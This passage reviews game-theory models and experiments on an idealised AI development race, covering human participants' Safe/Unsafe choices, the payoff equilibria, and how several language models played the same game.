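In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let Safe teams slow Unsafe rivals by giving up some of their own speed. Sanctions strong enough to stop a rival completely make safe play spread wherever it is better for both teams in a short race. Sanctions can also slow teams where speed would be useful, but rewards for safe play avoid this problem.

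### An experiment with 340 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other, and in every round both chose Safe (one step) or Unsafe (1.5 steps) at the same time. The payoffs per round were:

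| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split the 100. A winner or tied player then faced a private risk of losing everything earned in the race. That risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

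For players who always make the same choice, nine rounds give a simple benchmark. Two Safe players each get 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. With p as the maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Against a Safe rival, Unsafe is better if 121.6(1 − p) > 59, or p is below 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, it is better if 68(1 − p) > 5.4, or p is below 0.921. Mutual Unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, mutual Safe play is the only one when p is above 0.921, and both are equilibria in between.

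Mutual Unsafe play also has the higher joint payoff when 68(1 − p) is more than 59, which means p is below about 0.13. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.515, and none of the three groups played in that range. Racing is good for both players when p is 0.1, and they face a coordination game when p is 0.6 or 0.9.

In those two coordination games, a player needs very different levels of confidence to choose Safe. At 60%, it should choose Safe only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will, while at 90% it needs to be only 3% sure.

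Always playing Safe is no longer an equilibrium when strategies can react to the rival, because a player who opens with Unsafe and then copies a rival that always plays Safe wins by half a step at very little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han add two copying strategies, one opening with Safe and one with Unsafe, the equilibria at 10% and 60% consist of unsafe play. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy. In both versions of the theory, players have a much stronger reason to play Safe at 90% than at 60%.

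### What the participants did

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

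At the highest level, a winner who had played Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about a 50% chance of losing everything. Based on the players' average choices, the joint payoff at that level was roughly 60 to 70, compared with 118 for two players who always choose Safe and 14 for two who always choose Unsafe. At the 60% level, the estimate is between 80 and 90, also compared with 118. At the 10% level, the players lost almost nothing, because racing gave close to the maximum joint payoff.

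The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant in a version of the analysis that ignores players' first choices. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was instead associated with more unsafe play.

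The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe, a player who had just chosen Safe had 83% higher odds of switching to Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned either analysis in advance, but the second result fits many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy each other.

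The falling-behind effect differs from Kassab and Xie's finding that followers made the least effort. This may be because a follower in a patent race has to pay for extra effort and will probably lose anyway, whereas here Unsafe earns more than Safe in every round and a player who ends up losing never faces the setback.

### From a two-pound prize to firms and states

The prize of 100 was worth £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5 in the whole session. With so little at stake, people may not have bothered to think about the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk. A government or a large company could hire analysts to do the calculation, but it would also have to estimate the risk itself, whereas the participants could see theirs on the screen.

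The game's structure limits the comparison more than the money does. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. At a maximum risk of 90%, deliberately staying half a step behind an Unsafe rival can therefore be a good plan, but it would be a very bad one if the rival's AI could get out of control and harm both sides, as in the running game.

Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. People working alone might have gambled just as much for the higher payoff per round. And the players were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, while the heads of AI companies and governments can. Communication made a large difference in the contests that Sheremeta reviewed.

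The tendency to copy a rival is more likely to carry over to real developers than any particular rate of unsafe play, since it appears in many games with different stakes. If it does, rivals who see one developer take a shortcut could take one too, even when the payoffs alone wouldn't require it.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the average rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were more cautious than people, at 22% and 33%.

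The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for five of the language models. The first row shows the prediction of Fernández Domingos and Han's model, in which players copy successful strategies.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
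| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5, which isn't in that comparison, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also chose Safe nearly every time at 60% risk. At every risk level, two copies playing this way reach the better of the two outcomes in which both players make the same choice. This is easier for copies than for strangers, because when a model plays Safe against itself, its rival always plays Safe too.

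Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. The people played all 11, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three. This supports the paper's title, but the comparison is a little unfair because sixty runs of one model are more like one person playing sixty times than like sixty people. The seven models also differed greatly from one another.

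The models' choices also depend heavily on the prompt. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a detailed test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating an expected payoff. Such a model can produce a plausible series of moves without calculating the expected payoff of any of them.

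### More than two companies

The pressure to play Unsafe should grow with more companies. Pham and colleagues keep the prize at 100 and the benefit shared each round at 4, so adding a third company leaves less for each. If each company makes the same choice in every round, we can use the payoffs to calculate the lowest maximum risk at which all playing Safe is an equilibrium. The last two columns show how often the two models in this part of the study chose Unsafe, averaged over the three risk levels.

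| Companies | Lowest maximum risk for an all-Safe equilibrium | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% | 84% |

At a maximum risk of 60%, all-Safe is an equilibrium with two companies but not with three. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe far more often with three companies than with two, but the two-company figures come from separate runs with a different prompt. The change in equilibria is also unlikely to explain the increase. With three companies, all-Safe is an equilibrium at 90% risk but not at 10% or 60%, yet GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 82% of the time at 90% and 84% of the time at both 10% and 60%.
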